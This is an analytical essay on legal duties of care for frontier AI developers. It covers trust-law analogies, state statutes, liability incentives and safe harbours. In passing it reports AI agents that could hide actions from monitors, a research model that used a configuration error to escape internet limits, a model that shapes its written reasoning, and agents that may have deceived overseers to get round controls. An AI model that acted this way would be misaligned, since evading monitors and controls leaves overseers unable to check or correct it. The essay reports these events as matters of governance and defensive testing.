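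The 2 per cent figure is the least realistic part of the example, since nobody has seen enough AI disasters to tell a 2 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk. But the expert doesn't need that much precision. If each regime reduces the risk by the same proportion as in the example, the comprehensive one pays for itself whenever the starting risk is above 0.375 per cent, so the expert would make the same choice even if the 2 per cent estimate were five times too high.

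The example also leaves out the option of not releasing the model. Even the comprehensive regime leaves a 0.1 per cent risk, an expected loss of $200 million on top of the $200 million spent on safety. If the model would do people less than $400 million of good, a prudent developer would not release it. The figures include only the money spent on safeguards, though a filter that stops criminals may also stop a hospital's security staff from testing their own systems. They treat deaths as a sum of money and ignore who suffers the loss. They also assume that the company acts as if it would pay for the whole harm, though Ramakrishnan's developer has $5 billion of assets and could not pay for it all.

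### Warning signs and outside help

The ordinary manager's estimate also has to be reasonable, and whether it is depends partly on how cheaply the company could have checked it. Suppose the 0.02 per cent is an average. The manager thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the model is dangerous, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and otherwise no risk. Without a test, the best choice is the basic regime, which costs $10 million and leaves an expected loss of $20 million, for a total of $30 million.

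Suppose a test would show which kind of model it is. In 99 cases out of a hundred the company would spend nothing on safeguards, and in the other it would buy the comprehensive regime, at a total cost of $400 million, including the remaining risk. The average cost would be $4 million, so the test is worth up to $26 million. A manager who skipped a $5 million test would have been careless even on his own low estimate. If he already had good evidence that the risk was exactly 0.02 per cent, the test would be worth nothing.

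Warning signs make a check more urgent, and sometimes, as with Barclays, the check is easy. Since the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has broadly reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those incidents may have been trivial, but the number of organisations suggests that the attack was part of a wider problem, which the company could find only by going through its records.

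Outside reviewers can find what the company's own staff miss. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A developer that hires reviewers, like Langbein's trustee who delegates, still has more to do. It should act on their findings and, where it can, let them confirm that the fixes work.

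A company can instead build the missing skill itself, as Anthropic tried to do. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September, and marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but if the claim is right, it now has the skill and, like the aunt who can read the accounts, would have to use it. It would have to run the system before releases, and it could not excuse a gap in its filters by saying that only a crowd of outsiders could have found it.

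Kierans and colleagues also want AI companies to write down how they trade off risk and benefit, and why. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut on security at nuclear plants, which found that operators who actively look for new risks and document how they deal with them can greatly reduce their liability. Decker and Rauhut tested the idea with judges, lawyers and insurers. Written records of AI companies' decisions would help a careful company defend itself in court as much as they would help people sue a careless one.

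### Monitoring and warning

Judges expect a trustee to keep track of what it has bought, so the trustee in *In re Church's Will* had to pay for missing a newspaper notice. Similarly, testing an AI system before release can't replace monitoring it afterward. Kierans and colleagues describe work by Rismani and colleagues, who applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices to machine-learning systems. The methods revealed hazards but needed continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable.

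OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal setting where they can use tools. But Astra's ability to shape its written reasoning may make those monitors less reliable. A company that knows this has to rely less on them and more on other safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access.

Monitoring also needs continuing control. A company that publishes a model's weights can't watch what people do with them or take them back. It is like a trustee buying something it can never sell, so it has to take nearly all of its care before publication. That doesn't make publication wrong. Ramakrishnan points out that open weights let independent researchers study a model's safety, which they can do with a closed model only if its owner allows it.

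In trust law, a trustee owes the duty to warn to the beneficiaries. Mrs Janes should have heard the arguments for and against keeping the Kodak shares. A developer's users are the nearest equivalent, but the people who most need a warning may be strangers to the developer, and their claim would have to rest on negligence instead.

OpenAI gave such a warning in October. While testing its defences, its agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. An attacker could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. A prudent expert would normally contact the people who can repair a flaw before telling the public, because a public warning also informs attackers.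 Kierans and colleagues describe this practice, called coordinated disclosure, as one basis of liability in cybersecurity, along with monitoring and a duty to issue repairs.

### Holding a model back

The comparison with trustees is weakest on the duty to decline to proceed. A trustee who refuses a risky bond can buy a safer one, and the beneficiaries lose only a little income. A developer that withholds a model may have nothing to offer in its place. Ramakrishnan thinks that once many models can attack computer systems, publishing one more might help defenders more than attackers. Withholding it would then be the less careful choice, so the duty can only be to decline when the remaining risk outweighs the model's benefits.

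OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) reported the decision in late September. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) attributed it to internal tests that had found problems with safety, alignment and task authorisation (whether a model does only what people have allowed it to do). In November OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the clearest case of a developer acting on private knowledge, since no outsider had those test results.

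OpenAI also paused training at least twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that in August OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. A short pause can be long enough if the new precautions are adequate when training resumes, but the public mostly has to take OpenAI's word that they were.

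Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards. The promise is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, under the policy's third version, the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts how Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed this change among his complaints. Dario Amodei replied by listing expensive things Anthropic had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that those decisions were expensive, but they don't show what the company would do the next time a rival was close behind.

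A bank can't defend a reckless loan by showing that another bank would have made it. An AI developer has a slightly better excuse when a rival would release an equally dangerous model, because both models could endanger the same people. If the rival were certain to release its model next month, Anthropic's restraint would protect the hospital patient for only a month. But Anthropic would have a strong interest in concluding that its rival would go ahead, and every other company could make the same argument. Hand's reply to the tug owners, that a whole trade may be too slow to take a sensible precaution, applies well here.

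Anthropic did slow down later in the year. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said in an essay that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the same essay as announcing a pause in general releases, a different measure, though the company could be doing both. Stopping before anything has gone wrong is closer to what a prudent trustee does than stopping afterwards. But the delay was voluntary, and nothing in Mathur's account suggests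 that Anthropic would have to do it again.

### What the statutes ask

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, but none sets a standard of care based on the developer's expertise. The bill that came closest was SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One factor in judging that care was how a company's safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and turned to a group of experts, whose report the legislature then cited in a narrower law, SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53 and two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of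 Progress, among its opponents.

The text the legislature kept, reproduced in AGORA's database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Size and computing power probably go together with skill, but an incompetent company that met both thresholds would have the same duties as a brilliant one. New York trust law similarly holds a bank to a professional's standard however weak its analysts are.

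The act requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover much of what a prudent expert would do, including assessing dangerous abilities, reviewing safeguards before release or extensive internal use, consulting third parties and responding to incidents. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The act doesn't define when a model is too dangerous to release, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

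A developer that publishes a demanding framework has to meet it, just as the neighbour who claimed to be a credit analyst has to perform like one. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the act protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to their employer or to regulators, so staff whose bosses overruled them could go to regulators.

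The act mentions due care only in its opening findings, where the legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A finding explains why legislators acted and doesn't impose a duty. Even if a court relied on this one, the amount of care would depend on the size of the risk. A developer's expertise could affect that amount only because an expert can foresee more risks than other people.

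The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding. It is slightly stricter than California's act because it asks companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, partly by lowering the penalties. Illinois followed in July 2026.

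| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | The company describes how it uses third parties |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | The company describes how it uses third parties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit |

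All three laws allow only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's ordinary deadline starts when the company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. This would put more pressure on a company that has the evidence but has not yet concluded that there was an incident, which seems to have been OpenAI's position for several days in July. The deadline would not start for a company that never looked at its records.

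Many harmful events would fall outside the reporting rules. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital and one patient died, the developer would probably not have to report it, because the laws are aimed mainly at models that escape control and at disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so California's act would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether they did.

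Of the three state laws, only Illinois's mentions expertise, and it requires it of the auditor. Under the senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a first, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that companies have until 2028 to prepare. But if a company faithfully followed a weak plan, even an expert auditor would have to report compliance.

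In New York and Illinois the state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's act does not let private individuals sue under it, but it leaves all other legal duties in place. The hospital patient's family could therefore still sue for negligence and might use the company's published framework as evidence of what it knew. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards have legal force, because juries consult them when deciding what was reasonable. They also propose that courts judging AI should base reasonableness on "domain knowledge of potential risk". That is closer to an expert standard than anything in the three statutes, but it is only an academic proposal.

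Another Illinois bill would have moved the law in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in the Senate in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that published both but carelessly ignored its own test results would not be liable for the resulting critical harms. The exemption resembles a trust clause that excuses a trustee from negligence, except that the victims of an AI disaster would not have agreed to it, as a settlor does.

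Amodei has asked for stricter rules than any of the three states has adopted. Under the principles he published in November, companies would have to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the danger unacceptable. A government could then enforce the duty to decline. An earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Calvin complained that the bill set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to stop a company, and thezvi doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

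## Would a stricter duty make developers safer, or less willing to look for dangers?

A stricter duty could make developers safer or discourage them from looking for dangers, depending mostly on what the law expects of a company that hasn't looked. If a company owes more care because it knows more, it can reduce its duty by running fewer tests and keeping fewer records. A rule meant to protect people such as hospital patients would then leave them less safe.

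### The reward for not looking

In the earlier example, a $5 million test shows whether a model is the one in a hundred that needs the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million. Testing costs the company $7 million on average, including the safeguards it might lead to. Whether a company that cares only about its own costs will test depends on how a court would treat it if it hadn't. If the court would expect an untested company to buy the basic regime for $10 million, testing saves $3 million. But if the court would excuse the company because it knew of no danger, the company saves $7 million by not testing.

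Ramakrishnan thinks liability discourages companies from learning about their products' dangers even without a special rule for experts. Bad news about a product already hurts its maker's reputation, and lawsuits give the maker another reason to avoid it. Test results can help a victim prove that the product caused the injury. They can also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish especially bad conduct. A company that finds a worrying result therefore has reason not to follow it up or tell anyone.

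He expects the effect to be stronger in AI than in other industries. Carmakers and chemical companies answer to regulators who can demand tests or restrict sales, but the state laws on frontier models mostly require a company to describe its testing. He thinks it unwise to assume that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he doesn't assume they are purely selfish.

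Records can also help the company that keeps them. In its answer to the *Raine* lawsuit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including testing related to users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety scorecard. It could not have made that argument without testing the model. But records help most when the tests went well. If a company found a danger and released the model anyway, its records give the plaintiff strong evidence.

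Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm however little it knew, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve part of the problem at most, since proof of bad conduct would still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. The victim would also still have to prove which model caused the harm. A developer might be choosing between running a model on its own servers, where it can log what people do, and publishing the weights, where it can't. Publishing carries more risk of misuse but makes an attack much harder to trace. A jury deciding a negligence case might hold the riskier choice against the company, but under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of being hard to trace.

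### What chemical companies did

The closest evidence comes from the chemical industry. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, explains that American courts require victims of a toxic product to produce research showing that it can cause their injury. The manufacturer is much better placed to do that research, but if it does none, victims and governments probably won't either, and the manufacturer will usually escape liability. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". Her examples include asbestos, tobacco, the Dalkon Shield (a contraceptive device) and DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women.

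She also reports estimates of how many chemicals nobody had tested for toxicity, from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body.

| Type of chemical | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals in commerce | 76–82% |

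Federal law generally requires companies to test drugs and pesticides before selling them. It mostly doesn't require this for the last group in the table, and the study found that chemicals made in large quantities were no better tested than the rest.

The figures are good evidence that companies neglect safety research when they are allowed to, but weaker evidence that they do so for fear of lawsuits. By 1996, testing one chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million and did little for sales, because customers already assumed that products were safe. Wagner noted that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect safety testing for slow-acting harms. Some of the ignorance may also have been unintentional. She cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, which found that so many people shared the design work that managers could wrongly assume someone else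 had checked for safety.

AI developers would find ignorance less useful than chemical companies did. A cancer may appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes, and Wagner accepts that her argument may not hold for injuries that appear at once. An attack on a hospital is obvious the same day, and chatbot conversations leave a transcript. But developers still benefit from controlling who studies their products. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner argues that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that decides it. OpenAI and Anthropic can benefit in this way without distorting any research, because they already decide which evaluators see a model and for how long.

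### Making ignorance expensive

Even without a new statute, judges can weaken a company's incentive to avoid learning about dangers. Under the expert-manufacturer rule from *Borel*, a company that skipped a test a competent expert would have run must answer for the dangers the test would have revealed. The victim still has to prove that the test would have found the danger and that the company would have acted on it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects this burden of proof to defeat many claims, because nobody can trace a harmful answer back through the model to a missing test.

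Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules of proof for victims who can show serious carelessness. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew didn't notice he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain chose not to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the appeal court made the defendant pay in full. A developer that ran no tests is in much the same position as the captain. This is only a judicial habit, though, so a victim can't count on it.

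Holding companies to the skill they claim would help less. A company that advertises rigorous testing could not defend itself by saying it didn't know how to test, just as the neighbour could not defend himself by saying he had never been a credit analyst. But a company chooses what to claim, and its lawyers would soon advise it to claim less. State laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks prevent them from saying nothing, but a developer can still publish a framework that promises little.

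Ramakrishnan offers legislatures four stronger rules to consider. All of them would apply once a victim had successfully sued the developer:

- It would owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would owe extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent experts to look for risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, its officers and directors would be personally liable if it had not employed such experts.
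- After a catastrophe, it would owe penalties, or its officers and directors would be personally liable, if it had left out a safeguard that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

Under the last rule, a company that tested for two weeks could not defend itself by pointing to three rivals that did the same if a fourth had tested for six weeks. If every company stopped at two weeks, the rule would have no effect.

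He doubts that even these rules would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives a company some reason not to look for dangers. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do, before anyone is hurt. In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, Lin (2010) proposes a similar approach to chemicals through the ordinary courts. Failure to test would count as a public nuisance, meaning a wrong against the public as a whole, so nobody would need to show a physical injury first.

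A legal requirement can also fail if it covers only what a company already knows. America's Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to report evidence that a chemical is dangerous. Wagner points out that a company that reported a danger could expect demands for more tests or limits on sales, while one that had never looked had nothing to report. Only about 17 per cent of the notices that companies filed about new chemicals contained anything about long-term safety. The government could also order tests, but by 1989 it had complete results for just six chemicals and had not finished assessing any of them. Wagner (2004) later makes the same criticism of environmental law in general. New York's deadline for reporting AI incidents has the same weakness.

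Outside experts could fill the gap if they had a legal right of access, but at present they depend on the companies' cooperation. Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of those companies founded many of the leading evaluation groups and make up much of their staff. Some may still own shares. A statute could end the dependence on cooperation, but finding enough skilled people with no ties to the industry would be harder.

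### Harm too large to pay for

A company can't pay out more than it has, and this weakens every kind of liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The more profitable release carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in property damage, and the safer one a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion. The expected damage to everyone else is $50 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second. Under strict liability the company has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because a disaster would bankrupt it either way. Under negligence it has one, because a jury might clear it if it chose the safer release.

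That advantage depends on the standard the jury applies. In Ramakrishnan's other example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety regimes, and the possible loss is $200 billion. The table shows what each choice would cost the developer in safeguards and expected liability, which can't exceed its assets. The negligence columns assume that a jury clears any company that meets the jury's standard.

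| Regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced regime is good enough | Negligence, if only the comprehensive regime is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The company's cheapest choice is the basic regime under strict liability and the advanced regime under a moderate negligence standard. But if the jury demands the comprehensive regime, as an expert who knew the true risk should expect, the company does best to buy the basic regime and hope no disaster happens, so the highest standard produces less care than the moderate one. A company with more than about $30 billion to lose would buy the comprehensive regime, so the problem is worst for smaller developers and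 for disasters much larger than this one.

The arithmetic is simplified. Juries don't draw such sharp lines, and Ramakrishnan says only that the incentive will depend on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk. Executives would also lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy, which might make them more careful than the arithmetic implies.

Liability could even make a company more reckless after an accident. If it expects a ruinous judgment, it has little left to lose before the trial, and its best chance of survival may be to race ahead and earn enough to pay. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. He thinks a negligence rule may soften the effect, because behaving recklessly while awaiting trial would make a bad impression on the jury.

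In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil's answer to the limit on a company's assets is to change the law so that people can sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". The company would then pay damages while it still had money. But evidence of a near miss would expose the company to large damages, which gives it another reason not to investigate one.

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability

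Weil thinks negligence fails in a more basic way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that the law should treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, and so impose strict liability.

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Suppose a truck driver takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. He puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for it. If he were strictly liable for accidents, he would take the long route only when he valued the view more than the added risk. Weil argues that a developer is like the driver, because courts judging negligence consider whether the company left out a precaution, not whether it should have built the model at all. If a model causes harm that current science could not have predicted or prevented,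 he concludes, a court can't name a precaution the company should have taken.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpreventable, and he thinks a developer that did so would invite punitive damages.

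He seems right that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a dangerous model, but it is less certain that judges will often allow such claims. He accepts that judges sometimes dismiss them because they think legislators should decide the question, and he suggests elsewhere that judges may need to screen out some claims against AI developers to protect useful models.

Negligence and strict liability also treat the remaining risk differently. Even with the comprehensive regime, Ramakrishnan's model has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of harm. If releasing it is reasonable, a careful developer owes the victims nothing under negligence. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay, so it would count that risk, up to the limit of its assets, when deciding whether to build the model. This difference may matter more to the hospital patient's family than whether negligence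 covers the decision to build.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its developers admit that they don't know what it can do. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have. They might pay more for the extra coverage than the added safety is worth to them.

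Judges are unlikely to settle the dispute in Weil's favour on their own. They have generally refused to impose strict liability for selling dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to using them. Under the current Restatement, an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become common. But a legislature could declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

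### Whether skilled developers would leave

The worry that strict standards drive skilled people away dates back to the *Harvard College* case, and defenders of exemption clauses still raise it. There seems to be little direct evidence that this happens among trustees, and the experience of American pensions suggests otherwise.

The closest evidence on technology is a list of examples in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The policy writer Dean Ball notes there that Covid-19 vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media all had some protection from lawsuits, and argues that innovation happens where liability has gaps. But these examples don't show that the technologies would have failed without protection. Drug companies still develop drugs even though courts can hold them liable for selling one at all.

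Which developers a stricter duty drives out may matter more than how many. When a bank refuses a family trust, the job might go to a well-meaning uncle. If a careful AI company with a lot to lose gave up a line of research, a rival with fewer assets and less caution might take its place. A stricter duty could also burden small companies. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) points out that large laboratories have compliance teams to deal with vague and varying state rules, and that smaller developers may not be able to afford such teams.

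### Product liability bills and safe harbours

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for states. The broader one, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would then ask whether a model was defective, considering the quality of its safeguards, controls and pre-release testing. Ignorance of a danger would protect a developer less, because a model can be defective whatever its developer knew.

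The bill also addresses companies that avoid keeping records. A developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case. That should cover a company that never ran the tests as well as one that lost the results. When dividing damages among several defendants, the court would consider each one's access to information about the model's risks, so a company could not reduce its share by declining to look for them.

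Treating AI as a product in law has its own dangers. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax". Developers write safety measures as goals, such as filtering out harmful content. Each time the filter fails, the product departs from its maker's intentions, and the law may treat that as a malfunction however carefully the company built it. A company could then pay more because it tried to prevent a harm. The Institute's bill reduces this risk by including a test of whether safeguards were reasonably robust, but it leaves the older tests for defects in place.

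The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would adopt Weil's position. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. But the bill doesn't require them to hold insurance or any minimum assets. The Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes harm too large for any insurer to absorb. The bill also exempts passive investors and most cloud providers, who might have the money to pay. Ramakrishnan's developer would still have no financial reason to choose the safer release.

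Other proposals would reduce developers' liability if they accepted outside checks. California's SB 813, as AI Frontiers described it in 2025, would have shielded developers that met third-party safety standards, even if no law required those standards. Ball suggests two versions of a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. In one, developers would accept a central regulator. In the other, they would follow best practices set by the industry or a standards body, and a company that preferred its own methods could use them without the safe harbour's protection.

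A safe harbour would answer one of Wagner's complaints, that a manufacturer gets no reliable protection for an exemplary testing programme. Looking for dangers would then cost a developer less than not looking. However, AI Frontiers notes a shortage of qualified independent auditors and warns that companies might concentrate on paperwork. Like the Illinois exemption bill, a safe harbour could also protect a developer whose own staff knew of a danger that the published standards missed. One remedy would be to withdraw the protection for any danger that the company knew about and kept from its auditors. The company would then have a reason to tell them, and if the auditors could also run their own tests, it would gain little by not knowing about a danger.

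A safe harbour would stop the hospital patient's family from suing a careful developer and would give them no other way to be compensated. Ball doubts that liability alone does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs, and points to the American nuclear industry's federally supported insurance scheme as a possible long-term model. A similar fund for AI could compensate victims regardless of what the developer knew. Companies would then have less reason to hide the dangers they found, but they would also have less to lose by being careless unless their contributions to the fund depended on how well they tested.
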